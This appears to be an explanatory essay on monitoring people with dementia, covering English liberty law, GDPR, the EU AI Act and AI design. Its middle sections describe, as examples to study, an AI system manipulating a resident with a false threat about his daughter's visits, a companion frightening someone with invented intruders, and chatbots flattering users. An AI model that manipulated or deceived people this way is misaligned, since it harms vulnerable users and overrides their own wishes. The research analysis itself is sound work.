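Even a visit from an assessor does not guarantee that anyone hears a resident's objection. TW, a care home resident, repeatedly objected to her placement, but an experienced assessor who had been unable to engage with her concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. The council's social worker then gave evidence that the assessor had misunderstood the facts, and the council stopped defending the assessor's conclusion.

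Councils also have a reason to welcome smaller caseloads. In Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *After AGNI, are local authorities attempting to conclude proceedings inappropriately?* (2026), a barrister for one person argues that the ruling has led some councils to try to end cases when they should not. This is one side's argument, not a court's finding. Judges have not settled on a consistent approach. In the first published judgment, described in Bevan Brittan's *It's still a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the court found that a woman with a learning disability was still deprived of her liberty. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Report September 2026* (2026), that result is hard to reconcile with *AGNI*.

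### Mr Jenkins under the old and new tests

Suppose Sunny Meadows is in England and Mr Jenkins lacks the capacity to decide where to live. The main doors are locked, and staff can check at any time where he is. He would almost certainly count as deprived of his liberty under *Cheshire West* however he behaved, whereas under *AGNI* the answer depends on his behaviour.

| What staff see | Is he deprived of his liberty under the 2026 test? |
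|---|---|
| He likes the home, wears the tag and never tries the doors. | Probably not. He seems to accept living there, and the restrictions are fairly limited. |
| He likes the home but fights the tag. | Unclear. He objects to one restriction and not to living there, so staff should refer the case. |
| He tries the front door every day and asks to go home. | Probably yes. |
| He sits quietly under a ceiling radar, and nobody can tell what he thinks. | Unclear. Nobody may infer consent, but an assessor may find no confinement. |
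| His dementia is so severe that he cannot move or express any view. | No. In the judges' view, his condition keeps him there and nobody is preventing him from leaving. |

An objection to a single restriction can be important. *P's objections to early evening curfew are "compelling" evidence* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) describes a case in which someone objected to having to be home by early evening. This case is closest to the second row, but a curfew limits where a person can be, while a tag only shows where he is. Mr Jenkins's objection to the tag would be better evidence of confinement if staff used the tag to fetch him back from the balcony.

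The fourth row is the most troubling for monitoring. The judges thought a restriction is less likely to be a deprivation of liberty if the person does not experience it as a major intrusion. A sensor that nobody notices therefore counts for little, although it may allow closer supervision than any nurse could manage. The judges were aware of this danger, and paragraph 54 of the judgment lists electronic monitoring, alongside sedatives and physical restraint devices, among measures that carers could overuse, misuse or abuse. As with bed and chair alarms, an assessor should ask whether staff respond to the radar's alerts by sitting him down again.

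His earlier wishes play only a small part in this test, because valid consent concerns how he experiences his life now. If he once agreed to tracking but now fights the tag, his resistance makes an outside review more likely. A review is less likely if he refused trackers in writing but now enjoys his "new watch", although an assessor who did come should read what he wrote. Anyone who thinks earlier wishes should decide would consider this backwards, because the home is less likely to be reviewed when it is breaking his explicit instruction.

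Deciding whether he is deprived of his liberty does not settle whether the tag stays on. If he is, the assessors must consider whether the arrangements are in his best interests. If he is not, the home must still follow the checklist and the rule on restraint, and respect his right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention, but there is no automatic outside check.

### Cameras in American care homes

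Several American states regulate cameras that care home residents or their families want to put in a resident's room, usually because they fear neglect or abuse. In Texas, a guardian or legal representative can request a camera if the resident lacks capacity.

Minnesota gives the resident more say. A representative may consent for a resident who cannot understand the monitoring, but must first explain the device, including who may see the recordings, and ask whether the resident wants it. If the resident declines, in words or by a visible sign such as shaking their head, the representative cannot consent, whatever the resident's capacity. Anyone who shares the room must also agree.

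The Minnesota rule is clearer than anything in English law, and a care home could apply it to its own devices. But it works best before a camera is installed, when somebody has to ask the resident. It also doesn't protect a resident who once refused cameras and now nods politely when his daughter suggests one.

### Data protection and the EU AI Act

Data protection law gives residents more control over what happens to the records than over whether monitoring happens. Under both the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a care home needs a legal basis for collecting information about an identifiable resident, and a further justification for health data. Consent is one possible basis, but a home may be able to rely instead on its need to provide care, so Mr Jenkins's refusal would not automatically make the tag unlawful.

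He would have more power if the home relied on its own "legitimate interests", because he or someone acting for him could object, and the home would then have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue. The home must also collect only the data it needs, keep it no longer than necessary, and assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to seriously threaten people's rights. Giving data on his movements to developers of clinical algorithms would need its own justification and safeguards, even if the home had good reasons for locating him at lunchtime. The EU version of these rules covers Irish residential services, for which new guidance on CCTV appeared in September 2026.

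Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A fall detector that alerts a nurse would not normally be banned, even if the resident hated it, because it does not work by influencing what the resident does.

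A talking companion could more easily be unlawful. If it kept a confused woman in her chair by telling her there were intruders in the corridor, and she lost the ability to walk as a result, it would have used her dementia to change her behaviour and seriously harmed her. If it calmly suggested that she wait for a nurse, it would probably be lawful, even though she might move just as little.

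## How an AI system should weigh earlier instructions against present wishes

When software runs the monitoring, someone has to decide in advance what it will do if a person's earlier instructions conflict with their present wishes. A care worker who cannot fasten Mr Jenkins's bracelet can ask a colleague or come back after lunch. A system that controls the bracelet may have his instruction from two years ago to keep tracking him, and sensor records showing that he has pulled the strap off eleven times since Monday. It cannot establish whether he has capacity, because its sensors can detect that the strap is open but not whether he understands what the bracelet is for. His daughter may have bought the system, chosen the settings and kept the password.

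Personal agents, AI assistants that can spend money and send messages for someone, raise the same problem outside care homes. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease might tell her agent never to pay a stranger more than £200, whatever she says later. A year later, she might ask it to send £600 to a roofer. That request could result from a fraudster's phone call or a leaking roof.

People without dementia also use software to bind themselves. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes "commitment interfaces", which hold users to limits they set earlier on their use of an app or feature. Designers of all such tools must decide how strict to make the limits, since one that is too easy to override may not work. Dementia makes this decision harder, as it does with a Ulysses clause, because the woman with Alzheimer's disease may later be unable to judge whether her limit still suits her.

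### A formal model of changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with a similar case. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. Developers usually train AI systems to maximise a single reward function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for the person. If Alice's reward function changes, the developer has to choose which version to use.

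The standard model of such a system is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world (s), the actions available (a), the probability of each next state (s′) after each action, and a reward R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. The reward becomes Rθ(s, a, s′), so the reward for wearing the same bracelet can vary with the person's cognitive state.

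They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Both mixed cases are normatively ambiguous.

### Why each choice of preferences fails

Suppose Mr Jenkins agreed to tracking before his illness and now objects. An AI system controls his tag for ten days. One of its options is to coax him by spending the first day telling him that his daughter will stop visiting unless he wears the tag. He would hate that day and score it −8, but would then wear the tag willingly. The other scores are as follows.

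| His state of mind | A day with the tag | A day without it |
|---|---|---|
| When he agreed to tracking | +2 | 0 |
| Now, objecting | −5 | 0 |
| After coaxing | +3 | 0 |

**Initial preferences.** If the system goes by what he wanted when he agreed, ten days with the tag score 20 and ten days without it score 0. It therefore keeps the tag on, although he would score those days at −50 at the time. Carroll and colleagues call one version of this problem "reward lock-in", because the system entrenches preferences the person may have had good reason to change. The system also still has an incentive to coax him, because if he pulls the tag off half the time, forcing it on him scores only 10, whereas coaxing scores 20.

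**Current preferences.** A system that scores each day by how he feels at the time will coax him into wearing the tag, even though this way of scoring sounds kinder. Forcing the tag on him scores −50, and leaving it off scores 0. Coaxing scores −8 for the first day and 3 for each of the next nine, a total of 19. If the system planned only three days ahead, it would leave him alone, because the total for coaxing does not rise above zero until the fourth day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple problems in which one action changes the person permanently. If the new state of mind allows higher average scores, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring it about. Shorter planning does not reliably prevent manipulation, since some manipulation raises the score immediately.

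**Final preferences.** If the system judges all ten days by his final state of mind, coaxing scores 30, because by then he no longer minds even the day it frightened him. Under this objective, coaxing would be worthwhile even if the system planned only one day ahead. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this objective, which may help explain why chatbots flatter users.

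The scores do not show what is wrong with coaxing. On the first day, the system might instead patiently explain to Mr Jenkins that the bracelet is not a prisoner's tag. The conversation might upset him but leave him glad to wear it. The scores could be the same as for coaxing, yet most people would approve of the explanation. A developer therefore needs separate rules about how the system may influence him, such as a ban on lies and threats.

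Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One objective is to satisfy the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. In dementia, those preferences would partly reflect the illness, so using this objective means taking a side in the dispute between Dworkin and his critics over whether earlier or present wishes should prevail.

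Their most cautious objective, ParetoUD, allows an action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Forcing and coaxing Mr Jenkins both fail because he now objects to the tag. A tag in his cardigan pocket would pass if he knew about it and did not mind it in any of the three states. This is a good reason to look for such an option before deciding which of his wishes should take priority.

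But the test depends on what counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare the system with a world in which it does not exist, but admit that this world is hard to define. Without the tag, his daughter might ask the home to lock the balcony. And if he has worn the tag for a year, a developer could treat leaving it on as doing nothing. Taking it off would then fail the test, because it would leave his earlier self, who agreed to tracking, worse off.

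### Proposals since 2024

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should limit how they do it. Under one proposed limit, the system would estimate how strongly a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments and values conflict, add up the conflict over time and keep the total below a set level. Another limit requires that the person, judging from their final state of mind, would not seriously regret what happened.

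The second limit gives people with dementia little protection. Mr Jenkins has no regrets after the system coaxes him, and someone with severe dementia may be unable to look back on what happened and reject it. The first limit has a similar weakness, because his inner conflict also disappears if the system wears down his objection. Kanwal and Tran want a separate safeguard against manipulation, and people with dementia would have to rely on it for most of their protection.

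Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry about the opposite danger, that assistants will hold people to outdated values. They model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it by this rule:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × the user's current values

The learning rate, λ, determines how fast the estimate changes. The assistant also pulls its user towards the estimate. Tomašev and colleagues find that a fixed pull can stop people from adapting when their society changes, and they favour more adaptive assistants.

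The people in this model change partly by learning from their surroundings, which is a better reason to abandon an old value than losing it to dementia. The update rule would also be a poor way to store an instruction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weekly updates, Mr Jenkins's original wishes would make up less than half of the estimate after seven weeks. His written instruction would lose influence without anyone deciding to overrule it. A system should instead keep the instruction unchanged, with its date and his reasons, and record his present behaviour separately.

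*The Intercepted Self* (2025) suggests that users should be able to recognise what an assistant does as something they would or could have done themselves. When the woman set the £200 limit, she would have recognised a refusal to pay the roofer as her own decision, but she may not now.

### Three rules for the mixed cases

The simplest rule for a developer is to follow the earlier instruction. The system would keep tracking the man who agreed and now resists, and would call staff each time he took the tag off. It would stop tracking the man who refused in writing, even though he likes his "new watch". This rule protects people from fraudsters and coaxing, because nothing a person says later changes the result. But the instruction may not suit circumstances the person didn't foresee, staff would struggle with the first man every day, and whoever typed the instruction in would have great power.

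If the system follows the latest wish instead, the first man is free of the tag and the second keeps his watch. The system does not have to judge capacity, and a person who changes their mind for good reasons gets what they want. But the rule favours whoever spoke to the person last, such as a fraudster posing as a roofer. A system that can influence people could also create the wish it then follows. A resident who has not noticed a ceiling sensor may have no wish about it to follow.

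A third rule weighs the considerations against each other. It keeps the device if this total is above zero:

protection ± earlier wish − present objection

The earlier wish counts in favour of the device if the person agreed to it and against it if they refused. The case for protection depends on how much the device reduces the risk of harm and how severe and reversible that harm would be.

#### A case with numbers

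In this example, which uses invented figures, one point represents the harm of one morning's struggle over the tag. Over the three months until the next review, the tag reduces a man's risk of serious injury from 3% to 2%. The injury would be as bad as 1,000 struggles, and the rule doubles that because the injury is irreversible. Protection is therefore worth 0.01 × 1,000 × 2 = 20 points. The man who resists fights the tag on 30 mornings, so his objection is worth 30 points. The man who accepts the tag has no present objection, and his enjoyment of it adds no points because an ordinary watch would please him just as much.

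| Weight of the earlier wish | Agreed then, resists now | Refused then, accepts now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 + 5 − 30 = −5, remove | 20 − 5 = 15, keep |
| 15 | 20 + 15 − 30 = 5, keep | 20 − 15 = 5, keep |
| 25 | 20 + 25 − 30 = 15, keep | 20 − 25 = −5, remove |

With a weight of 5, the rule gives the same answers as following present wishes. At 15, it keeps both men on the tracker, as putting safety first would. At 25, it gives the same answers as Dworkin's view. The rule does not settle the dispute between these views, because choosing the weight means choosing between them.

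The result also depends on the other numbers. If the doors are locked and the tag mainly saves staff time, as at Sunny Meadows, protection might be worth only 2. With a weight of 15, the total is then −13 for both men, and both tags come off. If the harm were reversible, protection would be worth 10 instead of 20, and the man who resists would lose the tag at a weight of 15 but keep it at 25.

Small errors can also change the answer. With a weight of 5, the man who resists keeps the tag if it reduces his risk by 1.5 percentage points instead of 1. No study of monitoring comes close to measuring a difference that small for one person. A system that reported a total of −5 would therefore look far more precise than it was.

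His objection is easier to observe but also easier to manipulate. If a softer strap reduced the struggles from 30 to 20, the total would rise from −5 to 5, and keeping the tag would be reasonable. But hiding the tag or frightening him into silence could raise the total just as much, so developers should not train a system to maximise it, and nobody should count a drop in objections caused by deception or pressure.

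The weighted rule works better as a list of questions for people than as an instruction to software. The software can follow a simpler rule and alert staff if the man refused tracking earlier or refuses it now. If he agreed earlier but now resists, it pauses any tracking that is not urgent and asks staff to decide. If he refused earlier but now seems content, it shows staff what he wrote and does not treat his contentment as permission. This leaves the moral decision to someone who can talk to him, though it will sometimes interrupt busy staff unnecessarily.

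The woman's agent could similarly hold the £600 for a day while someone she has named checks the roofer. A delay protects her from an irreversible payment without refusing it, although it would be a nuisance if her roof were leaking.

### Published norms for Claude and ChatGPT

Developers who build such a system on a general AI model also inherit the norms set by the model's maker. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its mainline Claude models to behave. They should respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". They should also consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and encourage reliance only if the person would endorse it on reflection.

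Much depends on whether Mr Jenkins counts as a user. Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. It should consider other people's interests, but not treat what they say as instructions. If Sunny Meadows built its monitoring on Claude and only staff and relatives typed messages, Mr Jenkins might be neither an operator nor a user. Claude should still care about his wellbeing, but it would treat a report that he had pulled off the tag as information rather than as an instruction from him. If he could speak to Claude himself, he would be a user, and users have some entitlements that operators cannot override. The home should therefore give him a way to speak to Claude, or tell the system to treat his refusals as a user's.

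Claude should also be more cautious about requests that unlock unusual behaviour than about requests to act more conservatively. In monitoring, it can be hard to tell which kind a request is, because turning the tracker off protects his privacy but may put him in danger.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how ChatGPT should behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company's models should follow a chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case, partly out of respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

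*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Model Spec, gives the order of priority: OpenAI's own rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Within each level, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones. If that doesn't settle a conflict, later instructions take priority over earlier ones. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) for the August 2026 update concern matters such as teenagers and false premises, not conflicting instructions.

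Under that order, Alice gets her fast food because her second request is explicit and more recent. The same order could work badly for someone who has lost the ability to speak. If Mr Jenkins once typed "keep tracking me" and now shakes his head, a developer who read the order literally could treat his typed agreement as explicit and his refusal as implicit. The system would then keep tracking him, although it would stop if he could still say "take it off". OpenAI wrote these rules for conversations, so anyone using them for monitoring should count pushing a device away as an explicit refusal.

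### Safeguards at different stages of impairment

The best evidence on how people with cognitive impairment experience such safeguards comes from health and companionship apps, not monitoring. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people, of whom 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. The researchers interviewed 31 directly, for 35 to 55 minutes each. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, they interviewed a carer, and about half of these carers were doctors. The apps answered medical questions, managed daily health, trained memory or offered company. The researchers grouped the accounts into five mechanisms.

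- **AI capability constraint** limits what the system says. One man asked if his dizziness was serious, and the app told him there were many possible causes and he should contact a doctor.
- **Human oversight embedding** brings in someone else before the person acts. An app would not let another man change the time of a reminder until a second person had scanned their face.
- **Cognitive engagement maintenance** keeps the person thinking. When a man could not find his medicine, the app asked if he had opened a particular drawer the day before.
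- **Human–AI relationship regulation** limits how long or how intimately the person talks to the system, for example by suggesting that they do something else.
- **Risk transparency and control** covers warnings, recording notices and permission settings, which relatives often manage.

Carers valued these safeguards, but almost all the people with mild impairment described conflicts with them. The man who had asked about his dizziness trusted the app more because it did not pretend to know the answer, but he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A woman said "these accessibility designs themselves are big barriers", complaining that tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and other people's help.

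Accounts of people with severe impairment included few such complaints about the apps, but Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that the safeguards suited these people. They used the apps less, carers often operated the apps for them, and some may no longer have been able to recognise or express a problem. One carer said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told." Others may have adapted. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but was now "just right for me".

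The interviews are good evidence that safeguards meant for severe impairment can restrict people with mild impairment, because those people said so themselves. They are much weaker evidence that the safeguards help people with severe impairment, because all of those accounts came from carers. The study also took place at one point in time, so it does not show how anyone's view changed as their illness progressed.

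Meng and colleagues recommend adjusting safeguards to the person, based on clinical assessments and signs such as slow replies, frustration and consistently sound decisions. This could allow the man who wanted to change his own reminder to do so. But slow replies may also come from deafness, tiredness or a bad connection. A system could reasonably treat them as a reason to shorten its explanations, but not as a reason to transfer his decisions to his daughter.

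### Design choices

#### Who receives alerts

Designers often assume that alerts should go to a carer. *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI* (Lai, Black and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks whether someone with early dementia has followed a reminder. OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a follow-up question, such as how many pills are left in the morning pillbox, which a carer can approve or change. GPT-4 then rates the answer as high, medium or low concern for the carer. The carer can see even low-concern answers, so a daughter could find out every time her father forgot to water his plants.

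A less intrusive system would contact the person first when there is time. It might tell a man who has left his usual route that he seems to be far from home and ask if he wants it to ring someone. If he does not answer or may be in danger, it would alert whoever is best placed to reach him. A fall alarm should go straight to staff, because waiting for a reply would delay help. The relative who paid for the device does not need to see his location on an ordinary day.

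#### How the system registers refusal

Lai and colleagues tested their design on 64 past reminders from two pairs, each a carer and a person with dementia. GPT-4 generated the replies, which indicated that the task was done or not done, or were ambiguous. No category covered a person who did not want to be asked. Unclear or unusual answers could count as concerning under the scheme, so replying "mind your own business" might prompt more checking. Both people who helped design the system were carers, and someone with dementia might have noticed the missing category.

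A system should record possible refusals in a separate category, such as removing a tag, covering a camera, unplugging a sensor or telling the device to go away. Some entries would be wrong, because people also take off bracelets to wash. Staff could correct these entries after asking the person, but neither staff nor the buyer should be able to delete them. A ceiling sensor needs a visible switch that pauses it, though this helps only residents who understand or remember what the switch does. Other residents would still depend on staff to ask them.

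#### When the system calls a person

An AI system has reason to call a person when the user is in danger or when the user's earlier and present wishes conflict. Its own guess that a user lacks capacity is a poor reason to override them. Suppose a personal agent has 10,000 older users, of whom 200 cannot make a certain kind of payment decision. A detector that identifies 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 180 people correctly and 490 incorrectly, so nearly three quarters of the people it flagged could make the decision themselves.

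Such a flag might justify a gentle question or a short delay, but not handing the account to a relative. The person the system calls should be able to change the settings and should have no stake in the answer. If the woman's son expects to inherit her money, he is a poor choice to approve her spending. When she sets the limit, she should also decide what the agent will do if nobody answers.

#### When people review the settings

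Reviews need fixed dates. There should also be a review after repeated refusals, a hospital stay, a change of device, or a software update that lets a fall detector start recording someone's habits.

A developer could make some permissions expire unless someone renews them. This would suit location histories and data sharing, since stopping them rarely endangers anyone. It would be risky for a fall alarm, which could switch off because a manager was on holiday. The alarm should stay on, and the system should keep reminding staff until they review it.

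When the system adjusts its settings automatically, it should also distinguish between giving a person more control and taking control away. If a man repeatedly makes sound decisions about his reminders, the system could stop asking his daughter to confirm them. If he starts to struggle, it could offer more help, but a person should speak to him before the system takes a decision away. Otherwise he might lose control of one setting after another without anyone noticing that he had objected to the first change.
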